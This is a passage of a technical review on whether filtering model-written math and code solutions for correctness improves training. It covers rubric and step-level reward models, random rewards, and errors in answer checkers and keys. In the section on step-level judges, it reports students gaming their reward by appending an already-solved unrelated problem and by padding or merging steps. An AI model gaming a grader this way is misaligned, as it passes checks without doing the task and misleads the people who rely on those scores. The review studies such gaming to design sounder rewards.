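$$P(\text{flawed} \mid \text{correct}) = \frac{(1-s)\,g}{s + (1-s)\,g}$$

Suppose g, the chance that unsound reasoning still reaches the correct answer, is 5%. If the model solves a problem soundly nine times out of ten, only 0.6% of its correct answers come from flawed reasoning. If it solves the problem soundly one time in ten, the share is 31%. Wang and colleagues are right that g is small in math, but the flawed share also depends on s, the chance that the model solves the problem soundly, and MATH500 is easy for recent models. Developers usually want new training data for problems their models can barely solve, so a low flawed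 share on MATH500 is not very reassuring.

But even on MATH500, Mang and colleagues' annotators found flaws in 14% of correct solutions. Their weaker model may explain some of this, but the grading standard probably explains more. Both teams used Gemini 2.5 Pro as an automatic judge, but Wang and colleagues had it compare solutions with a reference, while Mang and colleagues had it look for six kinds of flaw and any imprecision. It caught 295 of the 304 solutions that Mang and colleagues' annotators considered flawed, but also flagged 93 of the 555 they considered sound. In total, it flagged 45% of the solutions, compared with the annotators' 35%. The audit prompt in *Beyond Correctness* (2025) is stricter in one respect, because it lists skipped steps as a flaw and nearly every short solution skips some.

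Annotators also disagree about whether reasoning contains an error. In the experiment by Uesato and colleagues, the 19.8% error rate is an average over annotators. The rate is 7.9% if both annotators must see an error and 31.7% if one is enough.

Some of the disagreement comes only from using different denominators. The figures in *Right Is Not Enough* imply that 59 solutions reached the correct answer through unsound reasoning. These make up 40% of all solutions, 50% of those with correct answers and 67% of those with unsound reasoning. The 50% figure is the one that matters for training data, because the filter has already removed the wrong answers.

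### Scoring solutions against a rubric

Mang and colleagues proposed to reward the argument directly. For each problem, Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a ten-point rubric that any valid method could satisfy. For example, a rubric might require the solver to state when a division is allowed, or to prove a pattern instead of testing a few cases. Gemini then scored sample solutions against the rubrics, and a 4-billion-parameter reward model learned to predict the scores. In the last stage of its training, its reward for predicting $\hat{s}$ was $1 - |\hat{s} - s|/10$, where $s$ was Gemini's score. The reward model took the problem, the rubric and the solution as input, and its score replaced the usual 1 or 0 in reinforcement learning.

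They trained one student with this reward and an otherwise identical one with an answer check, on about 9,000 problems. They counted an AIME 2024 problem as solved if at least one of 1,024 solutions had the right answer and reasoning that Gemini accepted. The answer-trained student solved 26.7% of the problems and the rubric-trained student 62.6%. When only the answer had to be right, they solved about 58% and 84%, so rewarding the reasoning didn't reduce accuracy. Miracle steps fell from 175 cases to 50, but irrelevant errors rose from 67 to 118, perhaps because the longer solutions left more room for small mistakes.

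Gemini wrote the rubrics, supplied the scores and judged the results, and the answer-trained student had no comparable help from a stronger model. The human annotators' results suggest a smaller effect. They found flaws in 152 of the answer-trained student's 403 correct solutions (38%) and in 153 of the rubric-trained student's 457 (33%), a difference that could be chance. The number of sound solutions rose from 251 to 304. So the rubric reward made the student better at solving problems, but it's less clear that the student's correct answers are much more trustworthy.

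### Solutions written to fit a known answer

The studies so far measure how many flawed solutions pass the filter. *Answer-Conditioned Chains of Thought Degrade Verifiable-Reasoning Distillation in Large Language Models* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, July 2026) measures how training on one kind of flawed solution affects a student model. The researchers had Qwen3-8B solve the same problems under two prompts. One contained only the problem, and the other also gave the correct answer and told the model to write reasoning that arrived at it. They kept solutions with correct final answers, using only the 935 problems that the model had solved under both prompts. Then they fine-tuned two copies of Qwen3-8B with the same settings, one on each set of solutions.

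The original model scored 95.2% on MATH500. The student trained on unaided solutions scored 95.1%, and the student trained on answer-conditioned solutions scored 78.9%, a loss of 16.2 points. On AIME problems from 2024 and 2025, the two students scored 71.7% and 44.4%, a loss of 27.2 points before rounding. On GSM8K, the loss was only 4.9 points. All figures are averages over three training runs.

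Every solution in both sets had passed the same answer check, so correctness can't explain the difference. Length doesn't explain it either. The answer-conditioned solutions were shorter, but a student trained on unaided solutions cut to match still scored 95.0%. The two sets differed in how the reasoning proceeded. A model that already knows the answer doesn't have to search for it, and 47.4% of the answer-conditioned solutions stated the answer in the first fifth of the reasoning, compared with 26.6% of the unaided ones. The student trained on the answer-conditioned solutions picked up this habit, which is useless on a test where nobody supplies the answer. It gave no usable answer to 7.4% of the MATH500 problems, compared with 0.4% for the other student, and made more mistakes on the problems it finished.

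A further test suggests that stating the answer early was the main cause. A student trained only on the 438 answer-conditioned solutions that did this scored 64.2%. When the researchers deleted the line in each solution that first stated the answer, about 1.4% of the text, and trained again, the score rose to 88.8%.

They also varied the instruction while still showing the model the answer.

| Instruction given with the answer | Student's MATH500 score (%) | Loss (points) |
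|---|---|---|
| Write reasoning that arrives at the answer | 78.9 | 16.2 |
| Derive the solution from scratch and give the answer only at the end | 90.7 | 4.3 |
| Neutral ("final-check") | 93.7 | 1.3 |
| Neutral ("out-of-band") | 94.3 | 0.7 |

Seeing the answer therefore did little harm by itself. Most of the loss came from asking the model to rationalize, meaning to justify a conclusion chosen in advance. The effect also appeared in code. Showing the model a reference program lowered the student's score by 9.5 points on MBPP+, a set of short Python tasks, even though every program in the training data had passed its tests. Scores did not clearly fall on two multiple-choice benchmarks, which require little derivation. The effect on MATH500 ranged from 1.2 to 29.8 points across the eight models that Lee and colleagues tested.

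STaR's hint step uses this kind of request, but only for problems that the model has failed. Lee and colleagues imitated it by adding hinted solutions to a set of unaided ones. For Qwen3-8B, hinted solutions made up 45.8% of the combined data, and the student scored 91.2%, compared with 95.2% when training left out the failed problems. For a weaker 7-billion-parameter model, the hints lowered the score by 1.5 points, but the student still finished at 90.7%, up from a starting score of 79.6%. So hints can hurt a strong model and still leave a weaker one with most of its gains. That fits STaR's original results, in which hints helped a very weak model learn addition but made little difference on GSM8K.

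The evidence for using a neutral instruction comes from the 935 problems that the generator could already solve unaided. Hints exist for the problems it can't solve, and a model that has to derive the answer honestly may still fail those.

The experiment is strong evidence that a correct answer doesn't make a solution good training data, but weaker evidence for using step-level judges. Lee and colleagues note that a solution can be correct and plausible at every step and still harm the student because of how the generator produced it. A judge that reads the steps one by one might well approve such a solution. Discarding solutions that give the answer early takes less work than judging every step, but it only partly fixes the problem. A student trained on the remaining answer-conditioned solutions scored 86.2%, compared with 94.8% for a student trained on unaided solutions to the same problems.

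### What step-level judges cost and how models exploit them

Supporters of ground-truth checks mainly reply that a process reward model is another learned judge. According to *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), such models reintroduce, at each step, the opportunity for gaming that verifiable rewards had removed from the final answer. They are also expensive to train. PRM800K took 800,000 human judgments to cover 12,000 problems, whereas an answer key needs one entry per problem.

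The labels have aged, too. Annotators for PRM800K stopped at the first mistake, but current reasoning models often notice a mistake and correct it. When the score is a product of step probabilities, a solution can never recover from one bad step. Gan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation*, therefore estimate two probabilities for each step: $\alpha_t$, that it breaks a valid argument, and $\beta_t$, that it repairs a broken one. The probability $v_t$ that the argument is valid after step t is then

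$$v_t = v_{t-1}(1-\alpha_t) + (1-v_{t-1})\,\beta_t$$

Suppose a dice solution starts out valid and then miscounts the even sums, with α = 0.85, so its validity drops to 0.15. If the next step recounts them correctly, with α = 0.05 and β = 0.8, validity rises to 0.82, while a product would have stayed at 0.15 or less. Because the last value depends on all the earlier ones, Gan and colleagues can also train on solutions that have only an answer label. They used a fifth of PRM800K and these cheaper labels, and in reinforcement learning their model did 2.1% better on average than Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, an established process reward model.

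In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) trained a model to judge reasoning steps without human labels or answer keys. They had a 32-billion-parameter model verify eight solutions to each of 8,000 problems, checking every solution 16 times, and labelled each step with the majority verdict. A 14-billion-parameter model trained on these labels scored 67.5 on ProcessBench, which tests whether a model can find the first wrong step. Training on a single verification per solution gave 63.9. Letting the verifier see the correct answer gave 66.4, slightly worse than the majority vote. The researchers' explanation is that a verifier that knows the answer tends to approve bad steps when the final answer is right and reject good ones when it is wrong.

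They then gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B a round of ordinary fine-tuning and trained it further with either their judges or an answer key as the reward. The table gives average accuracy on six math benchmarks.

| Reward | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None (fine-tuning only) | 34.5 |
| Answer key | 43.9 |
| Judge that gives a verdict on each step | 44.1 |
| Judge that explains its verdict on each step | 47.4 |

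A reward that didn't use reference answers beat the answer key by 3.5 points. The lead is less secure than it looks, because two of the six benchmarks are AIME exams with 30 problems each, and the gap on each exam is a single problem. Step labels alone don't seem to explain the lead, since the judge that labeled steps without explaining them only tied with the answer key. In a separate comparison on three of the benchmarks, that judge reached 34.0%, about the same as a judge that gave only an overall verdict (33.5%) and below the answer key (38%). The judge that wrote explanations reached 41.1%. The written reasoning accounted for the improvement, as it did for the generative judges that scored outcomes.

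Rahman and colleagues also saw students exploit the judges in three ways. Some students appended an unrelated problem that they had already solved. The judge graded that one and gave full marks, while accuracy on the real test fell to nearly zero. When part of the reward was the share of correct steps, students padded their solutions with trivial ones. The formula was

$$r = 0.4\,\frac{k}{n} + 0.6\,y$$

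where k of the n steps are correct and y is the overall verdict. With one wrong step in five, the first term is 0.32. If the student splits the same work into twenty steps, one of them wrong, it rises to 0.38 and the argument is no better. Under another formula, which divided the credit for each step by the number of steps, students did the reverse and put the whole solution into one step.

In the run that scored 47.4%, the judge examined each step, but the reward used only its final verdict. Fixed rules also gave zero to any solution with more than one boxed answer or any text after the answer. Crediting individual steps added about 3 points on the three-benchmark comparison, but that version was vulnerable to the padding trick until the researchers added a penalty for it.

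## The case that filtering for correctness adds little

Collecting answer keys and tests takes work, running reward models takes computing power, and any filter discards solutions that developers have already generated. Sceptics argue that filtering for correctness often brings no benefit. A strong generator is usually right anyway, and its wrong solutions still contain many sound steps. It also makes most of its mistakes on hard problems, so removing them leaves an easier dataset. They conclude that developers should choose good questions and a good generator, then train on whatever it writes.

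### A thousand experiments and no winning filter

Much of the evidence comes from the OpenThoughts project, in which Guha and colleagues ran more than 1,000 controlled experiments on training data for math, code and science. In each experiment, they changed one step of the data pipeline, produced 31,600 examples, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on them and averaged the model's scores on eight benchmarks.

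To compare answer filters, they applied each one to 63,200 answers and drew 31,600 examples from what remained. As controls, they used 31,600 unfiltered examples drawn at random and the full set of 63,200. The table gives results for math data with answers by DeepSeek-R1.

| Filter | Math benchmarks (%) | All benchmarks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| None (63,200 examples) | 65.6 | 41.9 |
| Random selection | 64.8 | 41.6 |
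| Remove answers with long paragraphs | 64.5 | 38.0 |
| Keep the shortest answers | 63.7 | 41.1 |
| Remove non-English answers | 63.1 | 41.1 |
| Keep answers that a GPT model verifies | 61.4 | 40.0 |

The standard error of the math scores is about one point, so several of these differences could be noise. But the only filter in the table that judged correctness did worst on math, 3.4 points below random selection. The best filter for code was a simple text classifier trained to tell DeepSeek-R1's answers from GPT-4o-mini's, and the best for science kept the longest answers. Neither checks whether an answer is right, and neither clearly beat keeping everything.

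Guha and colleagues therefore dropped answer filtering. Their final dataset has 1.2 million examples, and the 7-billion-parameter model they trained on it scored 53% on AIME 2025, about 15 points more than DeepSeek's fine-tuned model of that size. The choice of questions mattered far more than the choice of answers. The best and worst sources of code questions differed by 17.2 points, and selecting questions by difficulty or by the length of a model's response added about 4 points for math and 6 for code.

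Most of the 1,000 experiments tested other steps of the pipeline, so these results are narrower than they may appear. The filter for math answers relied on a language model's judgment rather than an answer key, and it may well have rejected correct answers to hard questions.

The team also tested more conventional checks on its earlier dataset of 114,000 examples. Replacing the language-model judge with Math-Verify, the rule-based checker, left 83,000 examples. The student trained on this smaller set scored 82.2% on MATH500, down from 89.0%, and 22.7% on AIME 2025, down from 44.0%. Math-Verify also graded those exams. When the team graded the same student's MATH500 answers with an older checker, its score was 55.0%, so the choice of grader can affect the score more than the choice of filter.

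For code, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini write a unit test for each Python answer, removed the examples that failed, and trained a student on 16,000 examples. That student scored 36.0% on LiveCodeBench, compared with 38.5% for a student trained on 16,000 random examples. But tests written by a weaker model are an unreliable way to check programs written by DeepSeek-R1. The experiments are good evidence against filtering with unreliable checks, but they don't show what a nearly perfect check would do.

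### Accurate solutions or more problems

Filtering changes both the share of solutions that are right (precision) and the share of problems that remain (coverage). In *FLAMES*, Seegmiller, Mehta and colleagues (2025) tried to separate these effects. They had one Qwen model write 150,000 math problems and another write three solutions to each. The problems had no answer keys, so the researchers used agreement among the three solutions as their main sign of correctness.

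They compared six rules for choosing training data, always using DeepSeek-Math-7B as the student. In one set of runs, the student trained on every problem a rule kept. In the other, it trained on 45,000 problems for each rule. The averages cover GSM8K and MATH.

| Rule | Problems kept | Average, all kept (%) | Average, 45,000 (%) | MATH only, 45,000 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three answers agree | 45,000 | 69.7 | 69.7 | 56.4 |
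| A model calls the problem solvable; keep the solution a reward model prefers | 70,000 | 71.2 | 69.6 | 56.3 |
| A model calls the problem solvable; keep the first solution | 70,000 | 71.2 | 69.4 | 55.6 |
| At least two answers agree | 90,000 | 72.0 | 69.1 | 56.1 |
| Keep the first solution to every problem | 150,000 | 73.0 | 69.6 | 55.8 |
| Majority answer if there is one, otherwise the first solution | 150,000 | 73.7 | 69.8 | 56.6 |

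When the student trained on everything each rule kept, the strictest rule gave the lowest score. One rule kept a problem only if at least two of the generator's three answers matched. Adding a fallback that kept the first solution when no two matched brought in 60,000 more problems. At most one of three different answers can be right, so these first solutions are right at most a third of the time on average, or slightly more if the program counted equivalent answers as different. Adding these mostly wrong solutions raised the student's average from 72.0% to 73.7%.

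When each of the six rules supplies 45,000 problems, their average scores lie within 0.7 points of one another. Seegmiller and colleagues see a benefit from precision in the MATH column, where the four rules that use agreement or a reward model score slightly higher than the two that take the first solution. The gap is at most a point on a test of 5,000 problems, which is close to what chance could produce. The stricter rules also select easier problems, so this column doesn't compare right and wrong solutions to the same problems.

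The last two rows come closer, because both rules keep all 150,000 problems and differ only in which solution they choose. Preferring the majority answer raised scores by 0.7 points on average, but all of that gain came from GSM8K, and the rule requires three solutions per problem instead of one. The researchers used the single-solution rule in their later experiments.

They also ran the solvability filter on the MATH test set, whose problems are all genuine, to see what it was removing. It rejected 30% of them, including half of those at the highest difficulty level. The filter removes hard problems as if they were broken, which is the harm sceptics have in mind.

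### Students trained only on wrong answers

*Shape of Thought* tests the sceptical view more harshly by training some models only on failed solutions. Gemma-2-27B-IT generated 64 solutions to each training problem, and the researchers sorted them by final answer. They then trained smaller models on solutions with wrong answers, those with right answers, or the human-written solutions that came with the datasets. For the Python tasks in MBPP, a program counted as wrong if it compiled but failed at least one test.

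The table shows results for the smallest Gemma student, which has 2 billion parameters. Countdown is a puzzle in which the solver uses arithmetic to reach a target number, using each given number exactly once. For example, given 3, 5 and 9 and a target of 24, 3 × 5 + 9 works. Countdown has no human-written solutions.

| Task | Human-written (%) | Wrong answers (%) | Right answers (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
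| GSM8K | 29 | 40 | 38 |
| MATH500 | 17 | 19 | 23 |
| MBPP | 22 | 26 | 29 |
| Countdown | – | 16 | 36 |

On all three tasks with human-written solutions, the student scored higher after training on a model's wrong solutions than after training on correct human ones. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model showed the same pattern on GSM8K, scoring 39% after training on human solutions, 59% on wrong model-written solutions and 58% on correct model-written ones.

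One explanation is that text by a related model is closer to what the student would write, so it is easier to learn from. At the start of training, the student's prediction error was 0.86 on human solutions to MATH problems and about 0.58 on model-written ones, whether right or wrong. To test this explanation, the researchers had the 27-billion-parameter model paraphrase the human solutions without adding anything. The small student's MATH500 score rose from 17% to 20%. A 9-billion-parameter student rose from 30% to 37%, above the 34% it reached with the generator's own correct solutions. Singh and colleagues had offered a similar explanation for why PaLM 2 learned more from its own solutions than from people's.

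The other explanation is that a wrong answer often comes from a small slip in a mostly sound argument. The researchers read ten wrong solutions by the Gemma generator and judged that six had only minor problems. They also read ten solutions with right answers and found four fundamentally flawed. One problem asked how many four-course programs a student can choose from six subjects if the program must include English and at least one of two math courses. The solution reached the correct answer, 9, by counting the programs with both math courses three times and leaving out those with only one.

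The human solutions are a weak baseline, though. After training on them, the small student scored 17% on MATH500, the same as the untrained model scored with four worked examples in its prompt. On GSM8K, the generator rarely failed, so each dataset had only 594 examples. The wrong solutions came from problems that the generator sometimes missed, while the right ones were a random sample, so the wrong set probably contained harder problems. The reported scores are also the best that each student reached at any point in training, so chance fluctuations can inflate them.

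A more useful comparison for a developer is between right and wrong answers from the same generator. In the table, training on right answers works better on every task except GSM8K, where the two are nearly equal. The gap is widest on Countdown, and it holds for the other students too. The Llama model scored 38% after training on right answers and 21% after training on wrong ones, and a small Qwen model scored 34% and 18%. A Countdown solution has few steps, and one wrong operation makes it incorrect. The wrong solutions still helped, since none of the untrained models solved any of these puzzles without examples in the prompt.

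The most informative experiment in *Shape of Thought* varied the errors while keeping the style nearly constant. The researchers had the generator write thoroughly flawed solutions, with invented formulas and false lemmas, and mixed them with its correct ones. The 2-billion-parameter student's MATH500 score fell steadily:

| Share of thoroughly flawed solutions | MATH500 (%) |
|---|---|
| 0% | 23 |
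| 25% | 18 |
| 50% | 14 |
| 75% | 12 |
| 100% | 8 |

The student's prediction error at the start of training was about the same for every mixture, so familiarity of style can't explain the decline. When trained only on flawed solutions, the student ended below the 12% it had scored before training with no examples in the prompt. Correct reasoning clearly matters, but a wrong final answer is a poor guide to how much of the reasoning is wrong.

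### Rewards decided by a coin toss

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B with randomly assigned rewards, and its MATH500 accuracy rose by 21.4 points. Rewards based on the true answers raised it by 29.1 points. Taken at face value, these results mean that a reward with no information about correctness produced nearly three-quarters of the gain from rewarding true answers.

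In theory this shouldn't happen. If a fair coin decides each reward, a solution's advantage in GRPO is as likely to be positive as negative, whatever the solution contains:

$$\mathbb{E}[A_i \mid y_i] = 0$$

Averaged over many tosses, the updates should cancel out. Shao and colleagues propose that a safeguard in GRPO called clipping upsets the balance. Clipping removes the incentive to raise a token's probability beyond a fixed multiple of its old value:

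$$\frac{p_{\text{new}}}{p_{\text{old}}} \le 1 + \varepsilon$$

If ε is 0.2, a token with a probability of 0.01 reaches the clipping limit at 0.012. A token with a probability of 0.9 would reach it at 1.08, which is impossible, so clipping never limits its increase. Random rewards could then strengthen whatever the model already tends to do. Qwen2.5-Math often reasons by writing Python code without running it, and the share of solutions that did so rose from 65% to over 90% during training. On this account, the model improved because training strengthened a habit that already helped it solve problems.

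Other models often lack the habit of using code, and Shao and colleagues found that random and other uninformative rewards often failed to help Llama 3 and OLMo 2. But this habit can't fully explain why such rewards sometimes help. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) found that uninformative rewards helped a Llama model on two kinds of logic task, even though that model almost never used code, before or after training.

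A second explanation is contamination, meaning that the test problems were in the model's training data. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on noisy rewards, cites an experiment that gave models 60% of each MATH500 problem and asked for the rest. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reconstructed 54.6% of the problems, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. On a clean benchmark, only correct rewards gave stable gains, and the gains from random rewards largely vanished on AIME 2025, which is newer than the model. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes that uninformative rewards switch the model from reasoning to retrieving stored answers.

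Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, dispute both accounts. They derive an upper bound on the effect of clipping and conclude that the effect is too small to act as a learning signal. Clipping instead makes the model's output less varied, which doesn't guarantee better answers. They also report gains from random rewards in Llama and QwQ models, where contamination is a less likely cause than in Qwen-Math.

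Chen and colleagues attribute the improvement to the model's strength. If six of a model's eight solutions are wrong, a coin toss rewards three wrong ones on average, but if only two are wrong, it rewards one. Random rewards therefore mislead a strong model less often. This is a better explanation of why a strong model escapes damage than of why one improves by 20 points. They also did most of their testing on MATH500, the benchmark under suspicion.

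Part of the gain may not be real. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu compared the scores in several reinforcement learning papers, including the one by Shao and colleagues, with official and standardized results for the same models, and found discrepancies. They argue that training should at least beat what a few examples in the prompt can achieve without it. If the starting score is too low, some of the apparent improvement is only the model learning to answer in the expected format. Chen and colleagues cite a study by Oertell and colleagues in which random rewards gave no consistent improvement and sometimes made results worse.

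### Random rewards as a probe

In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) used random rewards as a measuring tool. They trained saved copies of OLMo-2-7B from different points in its development, using newly generated arithmetic problems in the style of GSM8K. A random reward carries no information about which answers are right, so any improvement must draw on what the model has already learned and on the information in the prompt.

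Early in pretraining, neither true nor random rewards helped. At a checkpoint near the end, true rewards raised accuracy from 2.5% by an average of 79.5 points, while random rewards added 4.3. At the next checkpoint, just after the start of mid-training, a stage that uses selected, task-focused text, random rewards raised accuracy from 13.5% by an average of 26.8 points. Four of the eight runs accounted for this gain, ending between 59.0% and 77.5%. The effect was erratic across twelve mid-training checkpoints, with the average change ranging from −11.8 to +26.8 points and exceeding 10 points at only three of them.

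Because the problems were new, memorized test answers can't account for all of these gains. Mao and colleagues also tested the explanation based on strength by training the late-pretraining copy and the early mid-training copy on the same stored solutions with the same random rewards. The mid-training copy still gained more, by 13.7 points against 2.9 with one set of solutions and 4.5 against 0.6 with the other. Some of the effect must therefore come from the model being trained, regardless of the quality of the solutions.

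In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the math questions with random tokens. When the prompt kept the instruction to solve a math problem, accuracy in one of 32 runs still rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, accuracy never went above 23%. The researchers acknowledge that the model may simply be getting more reliable at producing answers it could already find.

The dispute over the mechanism is unresolved, but it doesn't make true rewards unnecessary. They did better than random ones for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and far better for OLMo-2 late in pretraining. In Agnihotri and Kapoor's experiment with Qwen3-1.7B, random rewards did almost nothing. The dispute does undermine the habit of crediting a reward with the whole gain over an untrained Qwen model. For instance, any reward at all might have produced some of the gain that Qwen2.5-Math-7B made with Rahman and colleagues'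 judges. Their comparison between the judges and an answer key is safer evidence.

### When filtering pays

A correctness filter has less to remove when the generator is more accurate. Suppose a checker rejects every wrong solution and also 10% of the right ones. Out of 1,000 solutions, it discards 50 wrong ones and 95 right ones if the generator is right 95% of the time, but 600 wrong ones and 40 right ones if the generator is right 40% of the time. Guha and colleagues used one of the strongest open models of its time, so their filters may have had few errors to remove on many questions. *Shape of Thought* suggests that the kind of error also matters, since arithmetic slips harm a student model much less than invented formulas do.

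The generator makes more mistakes on difficult problems, so a filter has more wrong solutions to remove, but it is also most likely to remove these problems altogether. Filtering seems most useful where one mistake ruins a solution, as in Countdown, and least useful where a failed attempt still demonstrates most of the method.

The effect of verification may also depend on the student's size. When Guha and colleagues retrained their early models without verifying the answers, the average score of the 32-billion-parameter student fell from 64.5% to 62.1%, while that of the 7-billion-parameter student rose from 41.9% to 45.0%. A larger model might learn a generator's errors more faithfully. But at both sizes the biggest difference was on the science benchmarks, and the team had never verified the science answers, so something other than the removal of wrong answers was probably at work, perhaps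 the amount or mix of data. Nearly all the other evidence against filtering in fine-tuning comes from students with fewer than 10 billion parameters, so it is weak evidence about larger ones.

Much of the remaining disagreement comes from differences in what the experiments hold fixed. If the budget for generating solutions is fixed, filtering shrinks the dataset, and *FLAMES* shows that losing those problems can hurt more than keeping the errors. Filtering to a fixed number of examples made little difference in *FLAMES* and sometimes hurt in OpenThoughts. Choosing better solutions to the same problems seems to help, slightly in *FLAMES* and more clearly in an experiment with formally correct code that the next section describes.

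A developer can often get the benefit of filtering without losing as many problems by filtering solutions instead of problems. Rejection sampling with 16 attempts per problem drops a problem only if all 16 fail, while a filter on a single attempt drops it after one failure. Allowing extra attempts at the hardest questions, as Xu and colleagues did in KodCode, keeps more of them. For questions that still have no accepted solution, the fallback rule in *FLAMES* suggests that an unverified attempt can be better than none.

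## How often answer checkers and unit tests are wrong

Answer checkers and unit tests tend to err in opposite directions. A wrong answer seldom matches the key by chance, but a checker often rejects a correct answer written in a form it can't handle. A test suite accepts any program that passes all its tests, so a suite with few tests lets wrong programs through. Language models can also write incorrect tests, which often reject correct programs.

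### Correct answers that fail the comparison

*Checking the Checkers* cites measurements in which at least 99% of the math answers that rule-based checkers accepted were correct. The same checkers accepted only 86 to 93% of correct math answers and 35 to 58% of correct answers to general science questions.

In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Esther Xin looked for the causes of checker errors without having anyone grade answers. Xin took 4,990 reference answers, 2,000 of them synthetic, and rewrote them in ways that can't change their meaning, such as adding a space or turning a fraction into a decimal. A checker that rejects one of these rewrites has made a mistake. To find false positives, Xin also made rewrites that did change the meaning, for instance by adding 1. Four checkers gave 307,420 verdicts in all.

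| Checker | Equivalent answers accepted (%) | Main cause of failure |
|---|---|---|
| String normalizer used with DeepSeekMath | 95.2 | Spaces and punctuation |
| Three-stage checker (text, then numbers, then algebra) | 87.3 | Answers it cannot parse |
| Math-Verify, default setting | 79.9 | Spaces and punctuation |
| Math-Verify, plain expressions only | 53.8 | Spaces and punctuation |

Most of these failures have little to do with mathematics. In Math-Verify's default setting, spaces and punctuation caused 93.0% of them. For example, it accepted a typeset 1/2 but rejected it when a period followed. The two versions of Math-Verify disagreed on 49.9% of the rewrites, so a reported accuracy means little unless the checker's settings are reported too.

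The ranking is less informative than it looks, because Xin scored each checker only on the forms it is supposed to handle. The string normalizer rejected every set and every unreduced fraction, but these rejections didn't count against it. If all the rewrites counted, the string normalizer would be at about 87% and the plain-expression version of Math-Verify at about 42%, by Xin's figures.

The three-stage checker never rejected an equivalent answer that it could parse, but it had a different fault. It accepts a number a if it is close enough to the key k:

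$$\frac{|a-k|}{|k|} \le 10^{-4}$$

One of the four checkers accepted every off-by-one answer it judged when the key was 10,000 or more, and none when the key was smaller. For example, it accepted 10,001 when the key was 10,000. The other three checkers accepted no off-by-one answers, whatever the size of the key.

Xin's audit identifies the answer forms that each checker mishandles, but not how often models write them. A model that boxes its answer usually leaves the final period outside the box, for example. Xu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *TinyV*, counted mistaken rejections in real model output. A 7-billion-parameter reasoning model wrote four solutions to each of more than 250,000 problems. Prime Verifier, a widely used rule-based checker, rejected 226,000 solutions that contained a boxed answer. Two language models then compared those answers with the key, and both judged 87,000 (38.5%)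 correct. The researchers read 200 of the 87,000 and disagreed with the models' judgment on only one. The most common cause of the mistaken rejections was ordinary words in the answer or the key, followed by formatting and differences in notation, such as an interval in place of an inequality.

The 38.5% is a share of the rejected solutions, although the abstract describes it as a share of all responses. It depends on the generator as well as the checker, because a generator that is usually right produces few wrong answers to reject. The model wrote about a million solutions. If nearly all the solutions outside the 226,000 rejected ones were correct and accepted, the checker wrongly rejected only about 10% of the correct solutions, which agrees with the rates in *Checking the Checkers*.

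Checkers can be wrong more often on the problems that developers select for training. When Xu and colleagues ran reinforcement learning on 5,000 difficult questions, the checker wrongly rejected about 20% of all solutions. They chose questions with low pass rates, which probably also favored questions whose correct answers the checker doesn't recognize.

Their remedy, TinyV, is a 1.5-billion-parameter model that rechecks only the answers that the rule-based checker rejects and can accept them. It adds about 6% to the cost of training. Qwen2.5-7B averaged 54.5% on four benchmarks when trained with TinyV and 51.8% without it, and Qwen2.5-Math-7B averaged 60.0% and 57.2%. Most of the gain came from a benchmark that the researchers had assembled from 250 questions whose answers are hard to check. On the other three benchmarks, which are standard ones, four of the two models' six scores were higher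 with TinyV and two were lower. TinyV can only turn rejections into acceptances, so any wrong answer it accepts is an added false positive, and *Checking the Checkers* points out that TinyV's false positive rate is unreported.

A checker can also read the wrong part of a solution. *MATH-Beyond* (2025) lists checkers that ignore a boxed answer unless "Answer:" comes before it, and others that reject "C" when the key is "C) 1000". In another, debatable example, a model boxes the correct answer, 42, and later boxes 84. *MATH-Beyond* counts the solution as one the checker should accept because one box is right, but that rule would reward a model for boxing several guesses.

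### Mistakes in the answer key

Even a checker that compares answers perfectly gives the wrong result if the answer key is wrong. *ASyMOB* (2025) found a problem in OlympiadBench whose worked solution is y = ½√x, but a stray comma in the key turns this into "½, √x", so an automatic checker can't match the correct answer.

Auditors often look for such mistakes by giving the questions to strong models and rereading those on which a model disagrees with the key. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) checked 300 GSM8K questions this way in *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* and found one wrong key and 26 badly written questions, including one that begins with ten cattle stalls and later mentions twenty. Together these make up 9% of the sample, although the text of the paper puts the error rate at 5%. A similar check of 1,000 GSM8K problems in *KisMATH* (2025) found 11 wrong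 keys and 9 ambiguous questions, or 2%. *KisMATH* may have found a lower rate because it relied on disagreements with a single model, and because Vendrow and colleagues judged the wording more strictly. In both samples, about 1% or fewer of the keys were wrong. The method misses any mistake that the models share with the key, so the true rates could be higher.

More complicated questions have far more errors. For *OptiMind* (2025), experts spent a month cleaning sets of optimization word problems and found errors in 50% of the test items in IndustryOR and 41% of those in OptMATH. Some items lacked necessary data, some had no feasible solution, and others had the wrong answer. In *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), Zhu and Kang reviewed 600 training examples from BIRD, which asks a model to turn questions into database queries, and had to correct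 372 of them (62%).

An answer key can also be right but incomplete. Shao and colleagues built a math dataset from a model's wrong answers, and Zhu and Kang checked whether those answers really were wrong. They had GPT-5 Pro list every valid answer to each problem. For 9.0% of the problems, the key was missing a valid answer. Because of these omissions and failures to recognize equivalent forms of an answer, 16.4% of the answers labeled wrong were right.

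Answer keys for synthetic problems can be more reliable if a program computes them. *VeRA* (2026) uses this method to create new variants of competition problems, and experts approved all 220 they audited. Making the problems harder introduced more errors. Of 2,299 harder candidates, 1,733 passed the first audit and another 454 passed after repairs. Reliable keys for difficult synthetic problems may therefore still take a lot of expert time.

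### Wrong programs that pass

EvalPlus, a 2023 project, added tests to HumanEval to catch more wrong programs, much as AlphaCode's developers had done for contest problems. *Checking the Checkers* reports that EvalPlus expanded the tests 80-fold, which lowered models' pass@k scores by up to 19.3–28.9%. The project also found errors in 11% of HumanEval's reference solutions.

However, extra tests can be too strict. The same review cites a study of MBPP in which the original tests accepted 15.3% of the programs that an extended suite rejected. On inspection, only about half of the programs the suites disagreed on were wrong.

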